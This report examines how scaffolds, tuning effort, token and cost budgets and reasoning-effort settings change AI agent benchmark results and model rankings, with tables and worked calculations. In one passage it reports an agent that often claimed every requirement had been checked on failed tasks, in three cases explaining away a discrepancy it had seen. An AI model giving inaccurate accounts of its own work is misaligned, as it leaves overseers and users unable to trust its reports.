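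Some of these estimates rest on little data. On the competitive-programming benchmark USACO, for example, the data cover 13 models and two scaffolds but only 14 combinations, so only one model ran in both. The low figures are a good reason to test more scaffolds, but they don't measure precisely how often rankings change.

### When a new scaffold looks like a rerun

METR found almost no effect when it tested Claude Code and Codex, two of the best-known commercial scaffolds. Readers had asked whether its time horizons were too low because it used its own simple scaffolds instead. To check, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Claude Code in February 2026, and GPT-5 in both Triframe and Codex. Triframe is a METR scaffold that generates several possible actions, rates them and carries out only the best. When METR recalculated the horizons on random samples of its data, Claude Code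 beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what would be expected by chance. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%.

METR worried that Claude Code might need more tokens than ReAct, so it raised the token limit from 8 million to 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed. Claude Code and Codex may have shown no clear advantage partly because people normally use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, often ended its work by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. METR's own scaffolds were also strong baselines, since preliminary measurements suggest that each model was already running in the one that suited it better. Time horizons also have wide confidence intervals, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

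Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also found small differences in pass rate between scaffolds. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 on 50 terminal tasks in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. Qwen passed between 48% and 50% of the tasks, and MiniMax between 38% and 46%. The scaffolds differed somewhat in how they failed. Goose tended to stop when it got stuck, while OpenCode more often ran out of time and OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution.

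Vats and Golev's main result is that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, even though the agents took a similar number of turns. That ratio is hard to believe because Goose's total works out at only about 550 to 750 tokens per turn, and a scaffold normally sends the model its instructions and the history of the run every turn. Liu and Han measured about 800 tokens of fixed instructions per step in mini-SWE-agent, which has only one tool. Goose's count therefore almost certainly leaves out tokens that the others include, and Vats and Golev list differences in how tokens were counted as a possible cause of the gap.

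Other studies found smaller but substantial differences in cost. In Liu and Han's tests, the most expensive scaffold cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, but less than 10% more with Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, which makes each step expensive. But the scaffold with the shortest instructions isn't always the cheapest. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens of the three scaffolds.

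Liu and Han's main contribution was to rerun agents with nothing changed, which most scaffold studies don't do. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds typically changed 13% of results between pass and fail. Rerunning the same agent also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%. No scaffold consistently scored highest. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 of the 45 tasks in each of three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode.

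A second run can also make a scaffold effect appear or disappear. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's first run on the larger set of 445 tasks, its scores in the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a gap that would have passed the usual test of statistical significance if Liu and Han had stopped there. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a smaller study, found similar variation on 15 customer-service tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 53% and 73% in four scaffolds, but rerunning one of the 73% combinations unchanged produced a score of 87%.

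Some effects in Liu and Han's data are too large or too consistent to dismiss this way. OpenCode had an eight-point deficit with Qwen3.8-27B, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks, and did so in both runs. This makes it hard to pick one scaffold that is fair to every model. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that OpenCode suited all three models tested about equally well, and better on average than the other scaffolds, but Liu and Han's results suggest that this would not hold for every model.

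The choice of tasks is probably the main reason studies disagree. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested Kimi K3 on 642 repaired programming tasks. The model passed 97.5% in mini-SWE-agent, 96.0% in PI and 97.7% in OpenCode. In Li and colleagues' study, its score on Terminal-Bench ranged from 11.1% to 28.6%. A scaffold can't change a score much when the model passes nearly every task, as Kimi K3 did in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. Even there, it failed 26 tasks in PI and only 15 in OpenCode, a difference that someone who had to fix the failures would notice.

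Dan and colleagues calculate that the scaffold explains 0.3% of the variation in results, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. Those percentages come from three models that pass most of the tasks, so they are weak evidence about harder tasks. Inkling, the weakest of the three, still scored 7.5 points lower with PI than with OpenCode.

Studies also disagree because testers differ in how well they connect each scaffold to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. A bad connection can therefore be mistaken for a large scaffold effect. Studies of established products that already work with the benchmark will tend to find smaller differences than studies that include a hastily adapted scaffold.

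### Whether better models need the scaffold less

Early results from SWE-bench Verified offer limited support for the common expectation that scaffolds will matter less over time. The reasoning is that a stronger model should be able to work around a clumsy tool or recover from a vague error message. According to Guo and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. But the later range covers only three scaffolds, half as many as the earlier one, and faulty tasks left the newer models little room to score higher.

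Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, tested the idea more directly. They ran five Qwen models and five DeepSeek models, from older and weaker to newer and stronger, in the minimal mini-SWE-agent and the fuller OpenCode. On a sample of 300 bug reports and feature requests from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage fell from about 6 percentage points (18 extra passes) with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 (8 extra passes) with the strongest. With the DeepSeek models, however, OpenCode barely helped the oldest, helped those in the middle most, and scored almost the same as mini-SWE-agent with the newest.

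On more open-ended work, the pattern reversed. ProgramBench asks an agent to rebuild an entire program using a working copy that it can run but whose code it can't read. Only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode. On the full benchmark, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 in mini-SWE-agent and 51.7 in OpenCode, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved by a similar amount. On GitTaskBench, which gives agents varied jobs using existing software, OpenCode also did better only with strong enough models. Hu and colleagues suggest that weaker models can't make use of the extra tools on such tasks. They also suspect that developers have trained recent models heavily on bug-fixing, which would make the scaffold less important for that work.

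Hu and colleagues then added features to mini-SWE-agent one at a time to see which helped on ProgramBench. Dedicated tools for reading and editing files raised the two models' scores by 4.6 and 3.5 points. Specialised helper agents, which study the original program and compare its behaviour with the copy's, raised them by 5.9 and 4.5 points. Shortening the history of the run cut the text sent to the models by more than half but lowered their scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because it removed details they needed later. More general helpers, such as one for software design, also lowered the scores.

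Much of the benefit came from better exploration. In one task, the basic agent ran the original program 133 times, often to check small details, and its copy passed 25% of the tests. With all the new features, it ran the program 43 times and its copy passed 68%. In another task, the basic agent ran the original three times before writing its copy, which passed 62%. With the new features, it ran the original 45 times first, and the pass rate rose to 75%. Because Hu and colleagues designed the specialised helpers with ProgramBench in mind, the gains may be smaller on other work.

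Starace predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. Results on the easier GAIA questions fit this prediction when runs with connection errors are left out. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the most capable of the three was the most sensitive. The size of these gaps is uncertain because ReAct has different tools. GPT-5.5's gap on the harder questions was only 6 points, but it already scored about 76% in its worst scaffold.

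All of this is easier to explain by how many of the tasks a model can already do than by its general capability. A model that almost always passes has little to gain from a better scaffold, and a model that almost always fails may be unable to use one. Li and colleagues' Terminal-Bench results fit this fairly well. Across the four shared scaffolds, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score varied by only 6 points, because it solved almost nothing in any of them, while Claude Opus 5's varied by 27. GPT-6 Astra's varied by 11, so the model's own behavior matters too. Useful test tasks are ones that strong models sometimes fail, so they are often the tasks where the scaffold matters most.

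## Separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's

Anyone comparing two models has to decide which scaffold each one runs in. On the 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks that Li and colleagues used, the four usual ways of deciding give very different gaps between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra:

| Design | Question it answers | Claude's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One common scaffold | Which model does better in this scaffold? | +7.9 in OpenHands, −30.2 in PI |
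| Each model in its native scaffold | Which product does better? | −6.3 |
| Each model in the best of several scaffolds | Which model does better once someone has found a scaffold that suits it? | −3.2 |
| Every model in every scaffold | How much does the gap depend on the scaffold? | +7.9 to −30.2, average −13.1 |

The last two rows use the four scaffolds that ran both models.

### Four ways to assign scaffolds

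Running both models in one common scaffold is inexpensive and easy to explain. Zhu and colleagues favour this design. They would fix how the scaffold formats the history, presents tools and reads replies, while each benchmark keeps its own tasks and tools. This rules out a gap caused by giving one model better software, but the shared software may still suit one model better than the other. A table that lists only the OpenHands scores doesn't show whether it does.

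A shared scaffold may also treat models differently. Zhu and colleagues note that OpenAI's interface rejects one type of tool parameter that Google's accepts, so the tester must either simplify the tool for all models or write two versions. Some models send tool requests in a structured form, while others write them as text that the scaffold has to interpret. If that text contains a stray comma, some scaffolds correct it and others record a failed request.

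Results from native scaffolds are useful to a buyer who will use Claude Code or Codex as sold. But GPT-6 Astra's 6.3-point lead can't be credited to the model alone, because it includes any advantage that Codex has over Claude Code. Testers also have to adapt these products to run without a user. For *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR made the software retry requests that timed out and added messages telling the agent how many tokens it had left. Vendors may also train a version of a model for their own scaffold, as OpenAI did with GPT-5-Codex. METR used the ordinary GPT-5 and thought it plausible that GPT-5-Codex would work much better in Codex.

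Giving each model the best of several scaffolds is closer to what a careful engineering team would do, but which model leads depends on the scaffolds included. On TUA-Bench, GPT-6 Astra leads by 1.0 point when each model gets the best of the four shared scaffolds, but Claude leads by 2.5 points when native scaffolds are also included.

The best of several scores also tends to overstate a model's performance, because it is partly luck. Suppose four scaffolds suit a model equally well, and a rerun changes 13% of results, as Liu and Han found on hard tasks. On 63 tasks, the highest of the four scores would then exceed the model's true score by about two tasks on average, or 3.3 points. This bias roughly cancels when both models get the same number of tries, but it favors a vendor's own model when the vendor tries ten scaffolds for it and only one for a rival's.

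Measuring how much the gap between models depends on the scaffold requires running every model in every scaffold, which is expensive. At the prices Li and colleagues report, running Claude and GPT-6 Astra once in all four shared scaffolds cost about $7,000, compared with about $1,150 for OpenHands alone.

The average over the whole grid depends on which scaffolds the tester included, so it is easy to misread. Claude's average deficit is 13.1 points, but it falls to 7.4 without PI and grows to 20.1 without OpenHands. A tester who can't run the full grid can still run one alternative scaffold, as Starace recommends, to check whether the result is fragile. The second scaffold should be as different from the first as possible.

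### Calculating the interaction

The results from OpenHands and PI are enough to show how the calculation works. This table gives the number of tasks passed out of 63:

| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | 33.5 |
| PI | 19 | 38 | 28.5 |
| Average | 27.5 | 34.5 | 31 |

The model effect is the difference between the two column averages, which is 7 tasks, or 11.1 points, in favour of GPT-6 Astra. The scaffold effect is the difference between the two row averages, which is 5 tasks, or 7.9 points, in favour of OpenHands. The interaction effect is the amount by which the gap between the models changes when the scaffold changes:

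(36 − 31) − (19 − 38) = 24 tasks, or 38.1 points

The interaction is more than three times the size of the model effect. Without an interaction, the model and scaffold effects would add up, and Claude in OpenHands would pass 31 − 3.5 + 2.5 = 30 tasks, but it passed 36. *When Agents Fail* calls this kind of difference an interaction residual and calculates it the same way, by subtracting the model and scaffold averages from a combination's result and adding back the overall average. In a two-by-two table, all four residuals have the same size, here six tasks.

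These residuals matter to someone choosing an agent. On average, GPT-6 Astra is the better model and OpenHands is the better scaffold, so a company that picked each separately would choose GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands. That agent passed 31 tasks and came third out of the four combinations.

With an interaction this large, which model is better depends on the scaffold. Claude leads by 5 tasks in OpenHands and trails by 19 in the other scaffold, so its average deficit of 7 tasks describes neither. A company that splits similar work between the two scaffolds would get more passes from Claude only if it did more than 19/24 (about 79%) of the work in OpenHands.

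Many comparisons are much easier. GPT-6 Astra beats DeepSeek V4 Pro by 43 to 54 points in all four shared scaffolds. The scaffold changes that lead by up to 11 points, but it doesn't affect which model to choose for these tasks.

The 38-point interaction is probably an overestimate, because OpenHands and PI are the most extreme pair of the four and Li and colleagues counted only one run per task. The same calculation gives interactions in the same direction of 11.4 points on TUA-Bench and 7.5 on ALE-CLI. But large interactions also occur in studies that repeat their runs. *When Agents Fail* ran 45 SWE-bench tasks four times in each combination. MiniMax M3 beat DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview by 30.6 points in OpenCode and trailed it by 5.6 in Codex, an interaction of 36 points.

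### Tuning a scaffold without overfitting

All four designs can give misleading results if a scaffold doesn't work properly with one of the models, so testers usually adjust the prompt, tools and settings first. If they do this on the tasks used for the final score, they may adapt the agent to the quirks of those tasks. The score then overstates how well the agent will do on new ones.

METR avoids this by using two separate sets of tasks. It uses a small development set to choose a scaffold and fix obvious problems, then runs the agent on a larger test set to get the result. The tester should freeze the scaffold, prompt and settings between the two stages. Similar tasks, such as several bugs in the same program, should be in the same set. Otherwise, the tester will have tuned the agent on near-copies of test tasks.

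Some problems first appear during the test. An earlier guide from METR (2024) divides failures into three kinds to decide what a tester may still repair:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. One example is a bug that cuts off part of the instructions, and another is a model that waits for a user to confirm something. The tester may fix these during the test and rerun the task.
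- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as a model misunderstanding a difficult technical idea. The tester may try to reduce them on the development set but must leave them alone during the test.
- Trade-offs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent may check its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens, for example. The tester decides during development whether to repair these in both sets or only in the first.

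METR described these categories as informed guesses and had not tested them in a full evaluation. The guide was also meant for judging whether a single model is dangerous, where the main worry is scoring it too low. It therefore allows testers to count a run with a spurious failure as a success. That is too generous for comparing two models, because the model with more spurious failures would have more failed runs counted as successes. Fixing the cause of the failure and rerunning the task for both models is fairer.

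The sizes of the development and test sets are a compromise. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of AI institutes, suggests using two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. On a 63-task benchmark, that would leave 13 to 19 tasks for the score, each worth between five and eight percentage points. The guide describes these percentages as a rule of thumb and doesn't formally cover agents. For expensive agent tasks, METR's small development set and larger test set make more sense.

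A development score well above the test score is a warning sign of overfitting, especially if the agent fails in different ways on the two sets, though the development tasks may simply be easier. METR suggests also running a less tuned agent on the test tasks. If it scores higher than the tuned one, the extra tuning lowered performance. The tester should report this but keep the frozen agent's score as the main result, because switching agents at that point would be tuning on the test set.

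### Why both models need the same tuning effort

Tuning the scaffold can change a ranking even if nobody overfits. Hu and colleagues combined all the features they had tested on ProgramBench into one scaffold. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 in the basic scaffold and 50.3 in the improved one, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.1 and 51.4. DeepSeek leads in both, but a tester who improved the scaffold only for Qwen would report that Qwen leads by about 5 points.

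Published comparisons can easily contain this imbalance. Starace reports that Kwa and colleagues spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two of their models and less on the rest. That is reasonable for tracking a trend over six years, but it makes a small gap between one of those two models and any of the others hard to trust. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved models as much as five to twenty times the training compute would have.

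The institute also warns that current methods often transfer poorly between models. Tuning a scaffold for Claude and then running GPT in it therefore doesn't give both models equal effort, even though they run in the same software. Equal effort could mean the same number of hours, the same number of settings tried or the same spending on development runs, but none of these measures is perfect. An engineer who has used Claude every day for a year will get more out of an hour with Claude than with another model, and a model with an unusual interface may need a day of repairs before tuning can start.

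A practical rule is to fix the technical faults for both models first, then allow each the same number of settings and development runs. METR's 2024 guide suggests stopping after working through the five most important causes of failure. Both NAAIMES and the AI Security Institute want testers to record the attempts that didn't help. Without that record, a reader can't tell whether one model had many more chances to improve than the other.

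### Why a minimal scaffold isn't neutral

PI, a minimal scaffold with four tools and few instructions, favours models that already do the jobs it leaves out, such as setting time limits. Testers often choose minimal scaffolds because they seem neutral, with less in them that could favour one vendor.

Some of those habits come from training. Li and colleagues cite experiments with Polar, a system that trains models inside existing scaffolds. Training raised one model's score by 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the scaffold from the model's own vendor, and by 22.6 points in Codex. Most likely, the model already worked well in Qwen Code and had a lot to learn about Codex. If so, testing it in Codex before this training would have made it look far weaker than it was. Li and colleagues also cite Kim and colleagues' finding that agents trained in a minimal scaffold did much worse when their tools changed.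 A model trained mostly with a shell and a simple loop would have the same kind of advantage in a "neutral" test.

Starace's results support the same conclusion. On the harder GAIA questions, replacing the simple ReAct loop with the planner, actor and rater raised the three Claude models' scores by 19 to 28 points, excluding runs with connection errors. It raised Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score by 6 points and GPT-5.5's by 2. Using ReAct as the common scaffold would therefore have put the Claude models at a disadvantage, although ReAct's different tools may partly explain the gap.

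Even a general-purpose scaffold may have been built for a particular model. METR originally built Triframe for OpenAI's o1-preview, though it now considers Triframe suited to reasoning models in general. A minimal scaffold is still useful because it is cheap and easy for outsiders to inspect, but calling it neutral requires evidence that models rank in the same order with a fuller scaffold.

### The wording of instructions and tools

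Instructions are part of the scaffold, and their wording can suit one model better than another. Zhu and colleagues compare two scaffolds for testing tool use. One has about 200 words of instructions, which mainly specify the format of replies. The other has about 2,000 words, including worked examples and a procedure for making and revising plans.

Tool descriptions can matter just as much. In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026), GPT-4.1, an older model, attempted the same tasks with five versions of the descriptions. On one group of multi-step tasks, it completed 41.4% to 63.9% of the subtasks, depending on the version. On one group of single-step tasks, the range was narrower, from 67.4% to 75.5%.

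*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied sensitivity to wording on single-turn tasks, while an agent that misreads an instruction can carry the mistake into every later action. A misreading can therefore do more damage in a longer task, and results from question-answering tests may understate the problem for agents.

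The effect of wording also depends on what the tester measures. *Read and Ignore* (2026) studied what agents do when they can choose their own activities, and repeated part of the experiment with instructions reworded without changing their meaning. Both models still explored a lot and produced documents. But one model spent 2.7 to 3.7 turns per run probing the limits of its environment under the original wording, and 0.1 or less under the new wording. A comparison of the two models on that behaviour would have depended almost entirely on the wording.

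*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures an agent's sensitivity to wording by dividing its accuracy on paraphrased instructions by its accuracy on the originals, with the result capped at 1. The paper calculates a similar ratio for changes to the environment, such as renamed tool parameters.

Capping the ratio at 1 can hide a model's improvement under a new wording. Suppose model A scores 60% with the original wording and 50% with a paraphrase, while model B scores 50% with the original and 60% with the paraphrase. A's ratio is 0.83. B's is capped at 1, the same as if its score had not changed, even though it gained ten points and took the lead. For comparing models, it is better to publish each model's score with each wording.

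The four designs also apply to prompts. A tester can use one prompt for all models, each vendor's recommended prompt, the best of several prompts for each model, or every prompt with every model. NAAIMES says the right choice depends on the goal, but that the grading must always be the same for all models. One affordable approach is to write three or four paraphrases before seeing any results and use a different one for each repeated run. All models should get the same paraphrase in the same run, and someone should check that no paraphrase adds or drops a requirement.

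### What a regression adds

A grid with several models, several scaffolds and repeated runs contains more information than a table of averages can show. Mixed-effects logistic regression analyses each run separately. It estimates

log-odds of success = model + scaffold + (model × scaffold) + task

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The regression estimates a separate value for each model and scaffold, and it treats the tasks as a sample from a larger pool of tasks of varying difficulty. The term in brackets is the interaction. In the example above, Claude's odds of success were about 3.1 times as high in OpenHands as in PI, while GPT-6 Astra's were 0.64 times as high.

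This method accounts for repeated runs on the same task and still works when a few combinations are missing. The US standards agency NIST tested it on 22 models and three benchmarks. The method estimated accuracy correctly, measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler approaches, and showed how hard each item was.

Starace fitted the regression to the GAIA results with and without the interaction between model and scaffold. The statistic comparing the two fits was between 81 and 122, depending on how Starace handled the runs with errors. It would have been about 8 if scaffolds had affected all five models equally. For Claude Opus 4.7, the odds of success were about 3.3 times as high with the planner, actor and rater scaffold as with ReAct.

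Whether a model and a scaffold interact can depend on whether the effect is measured in log-odds or percentage points. Suppose a better scaffold doubles the odds of success for two models, one with a 90% success rate and one with a 50% rate. Their rates rise to 94.7% and 66.7%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 28. The regression shows no interaction because the odds doubled for both models. Someone choosing a model usually cares about percentage points, so a report should convert the estimates back.

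The regression can also average out differences like the one Starace saw between the easier and harder questions. It estimated one set of interactions for both levels, and the result mostly reflects the harder questions because there were more of them. It also assumed that changing the scaffold shifts a model's log-odds equally on every question. The hung commands and faulty edits that Li and colleagues found affect only some tasks, so an analysis that makes this assumption may understate the uncertainty in its results.

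No regression can separate things that always occurred together, such as ReAct's loop and its web browser in Starace's study.

### Swapping one component at a time

A more direct way to find the cause of a gap is to change one part of a scaffold and rerun both models. For example, a tester could give PI a five-minute limit on commands and change nothing else. If Claude then passed more than 19 tasks while GPT-6 Astra stayed at 38, the missing limit would explain part of the interaction. Li and colleagues did not run this kind of experiment, and they caution that their results don't isolate the effect of any single component.

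Hu and colleagues tested scaffold features separately and together, and their results show that a feature's measured value depends on what else is in the scaffold. With Qwen3.7-Max, the separate gains from file tools and specialised helpers add up to 10.5 points, but the scaffold with every feature gained only 7.4. The full scaffold also included two features that lowered the score on their own, and some of the useful features may have prevented the same failures.

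Testing every combination of model and scaffold components would separate their effects, but five optional components make 32 scaffolds, or 64 agents for two models. A check that needs fewer tests is to add each component to the basic scaffold and also remove it from the full one. If the two estimates of its effect agree, the component probably works independently of the others.

A scaffold component matters to a comparison of models mainly if it changes the gap between them. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the full set of features reduced DeepSeek's lead over Qwen only from 2.3 points to 1.1, because both models gained similar amounts. Features that raise both scores by seven points can matter a great deal to users while hardly affecting the ranking.

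### Deciding whether the model or the scaffold failed

Reading trajectories can suggest which component to test. Li and colleagues labelled each important step by who started it: the model alone, the model after a message from the scaffold, or the scaffold itself. These labels prevent some unfair conclusions about the model. For example, if a command hangs until the deadline and the model receives no message about it, the run is not evidence that the model can't recover from errors.

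*When Agents Fail* separates success from valid completion. A run is validly completed if it ends normally and leaves something the grader can read, whether right or wrong. A crash suggests a problem with the interface, a time limit or error handling, while a wrong answer from a run that ended normally is a reason to examine planning and execution. These categories are only a starting point for diagnosis. On ClawMark, a benchmark of multi-day workflows, Kimi K2.7 validly completed 100% of its runs in Codex but scored 12.0, while in OpenCode it validly completed only 88% but scored 70.4.

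The researchers found a fault in some of Kimi's runs, but it can't account for most of the 58-point gap. In these runs, Kimi's reasoning described its next action, but its reply contained neither a tool request nor any text. This happened in 40.5% of its runs in PI, where it also scored about 12, and in 6.8% of its runs in Codex. It never happened in OpenCode or in DeepAgents, where Kimi scored 58.7. But in both PI and Codex, the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the others.

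Many failures also have more than one cause. Kimi sent the same faulty edit request four times, and OpenHands stopped the run. Either a correct request or a scaffold that allowed more attempts might have saved the run, so it is arbitrary to record this as a model failure or a scaffold failure. A tester who counts such failures can make either the model or the scaffold look responsible by changing the rule for classifying them.

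Running the same model in another scaffold gives some evidence of whether the model or the scaffold caused a failure. Li and colleagues read all 45 of Kimi K3's Terminal-Bench failures in openJiuwen. In 35 of them, the agent finished by reporting that every requirement had been checked, and in three of those it had seen a discrepancy and explained it away. On one of the failed tasks, Kimi also failed the same two tests in PI, which makes openJiuwen an unlikely cause. But neither scaffold shows the agent the grader's criteria, so Kimi had to invent its own check in both. A pass in PI alone would not have proved that openJiuwen was at fault, because a rerun in openJiuwen might have passed too.

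A stronger test is to restart the run just before the failure. METR's 2024 guide allows testers to patch a fault and continue from that point. To measure how much the fault mattered, testers can continue the run ten times with the patch and ten times without it. If eight of the patched runs pass and only two of the others do, the fault was probably an important cause of that failure. Repeating this for a random sample of both models' failures would show whether the scaffold reduces one model's performance more than the other's, though only for faults that testers have noticed and know how to patch.

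## Setting equal budgets, effort levels and machines

Two models in the same scaffold can still work under different conditions. One may get more tokens, more time, a higher reasoning setting or a computer with more memory, and any of these can change a score by more than the gap between leading models. Testers can easily set most of these conditions, but deciding which ones should be equal is harder.

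### Equal in what?

A tester can limit tokens, money, time, steps or attempts, and a limit that is equal in one unit is usually unequal in the others. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long desktop jobs such as filing an expense claim, reports enough about each model to show the effect. These are averages per task, with every model at its highest reasoning setting and free to take several actions per turn:

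| Model | Tasks completed | Output tokens | Cost | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 37,100 | $25.50 | 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 150,000 | $33.60 | 161 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 224,000 | $72.40 | 103 |

GPT-5.5 completes more tasks than Opus 4.7 when each model is limited to about 37,000 output tokens per task, because the Claude models complete fewer tasks at settings that keep them within that limit. With a limit of $34 instead, Opus 4.7 completes more. GPT-5.5 would gain little from the unspent money, since its completion rate stayed near 14% whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps.

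Opus 4.7 writes four times as much as GPT-5.5 but costs only a third more, probably because output is a small part of the bill. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that input tokens, which include the re-sent history of the run, drive the cost of coding agents.

A comparison at equal cost can go out of date even if neither model changes, because vendors change their prices. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. Costs also depend on caching, because vendors charge less for text they have recently processed. At the prices in *ShellBench*, GPT-6 Astra's ordinary input costs a quarter more than Claude Fable 5.2's ($10 against $8 per million tokens), but its cached input costs five times as much ($1 against $0.20). GPT-6 Astra cost less than Claude Fable 5.2 in the PI scaffold but twice as much in OpenClaw.

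Token limits aren't affected by price changes, but vendors split text into tokens differently, and a limit on output doesn't count what the agent reads. Time limits penalise a model when its vendor's servers are busy. Step limits favour models that do more per step. When Opus 4.8 could batch its actions, it made 482 tool calls in 103 turns, but with one action per turn it needed 190 turns.

Scores also depend on how many attempts an agent gets and what feedback it receives after each one. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) let models keep submitting answers and counted a run as a success if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, this added 9.3 points when the models got no feedback and 25.2 when they were told whether each answer was correct. A user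 who can't tell which answer is right would gain less.

Limits should be high enough that neither model often reaches them when the test compares capability, but equal spending makes more sense when it compares value. A tester who sets high limits and logs tokens, cost and time at every step can later estimate which model would have led under a lower limit. This is only approximate because an agent may work differently when it is told that little of its budget is left.

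### What "high" effort means

Most leading models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it replies or acts. Levels such as low, medium, high, xhigh and max don't stand for fixed amounts of thinking. OpenAI says the setting "guides" the model, and AWS's *Adaptive thinking* calls it "soft guidance" for Claude. At medium effort, Claude may skip thinking on a very simple request.

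Default effort levels differ between models, so running each model at its default doesn't guarantee equal effort settings. According to Anthropic, most Claude models default to high, but Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 default to medium. OpenAI gives medium as the default for GPT-6.1 Sol.

The software between the tester and the model can also change what an effort level means. Kapoor and colleagues used a library that turned "high" into 4,096 reasoning tokens for Claude models, while OpenAI doesn't disclose what its levels allow. Epoch AI found that Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct effort setting when requests came through OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to many providers, so the open model gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. In *ShellBench*, the middle of three effort settings was "medium" for most models but "high" for Kimi K3.1 Pro. For Tencent's Hy4, the middle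 and top settings were both "on".

The choice of level can decide which model wins. *ShellBench* tested everyday jobs such as picking a restaurant from conflicting records, and these are its average pass rates over five scaffolds:

| Model | Lowest effort | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.6% | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 50.5% | 59.5% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60.4% | 59.4% | 56.3% |

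Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by ten points at low effort and trails it by three at high effort. Part of the ten-point lead may be because GPT-6.2 Astra thinks less when set to "low". Gemini 4 Carbon's decline comes mostly from PI, where its score fell from 61.3% to 46.0%. Without PI, its average drop is 1.3 points instead of 4.1. An unusually large share of its PI runs failed every criterion, which suggests that they produced no usable output. A technical fault is therefore at least as likely a cause as too much thinking.

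Data from Kapoor and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning did little for the models they tested. The study is often cited for the finding that more reasoning can lower accuracy, but it is weak evidence of that. It compared a lower and a higher reasoning setting in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. If effort made no difference, chance would produce that result in at least 18 of the 36. The models were also from 2025, and three of the four were Claude models with only 4,096 tokens to reason with. In *ShellBench*, 18 of 19 models scored higher at their highest setting than at their lowest.

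How much a model gains from higher effort varies widely. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran two models on 161 tasks and counted a task as passed only if all three runs succeeded. Going from low to high effort raised GPT-5.4's pass rate from 57.8% to 60.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32.3% to 55.9%, so GPT-5.4's lead shrank from 25.5 points to 4.3.

In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), which tests scientific judgement, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote about the same amount at their default settings, and GPT-6 Astra did much better. Opus matched it only at xhigh or max effort, where it wrote 14 to 23 times as many tokens. The difference in cost was far smaller. Opus cost $1.54 per episode at xhigh, and GPT-6 Astra cost $1.04.

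### How success grows with the budget

McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five benchmarks with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per run, and included earlier AISI results on hacking tasks. They compared scores at these limits with scores at the budgets testers usually allow. The extra tokens raised scores by about 12 points on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, but by only 1.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 0.3 on SWE-bench Pro. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

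The two software benchmarks gained little because their usual budgets are already large, at up to about 7 million and 16 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 1 million tokens would miss a much larger gain. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these benchmarks by about 25%.

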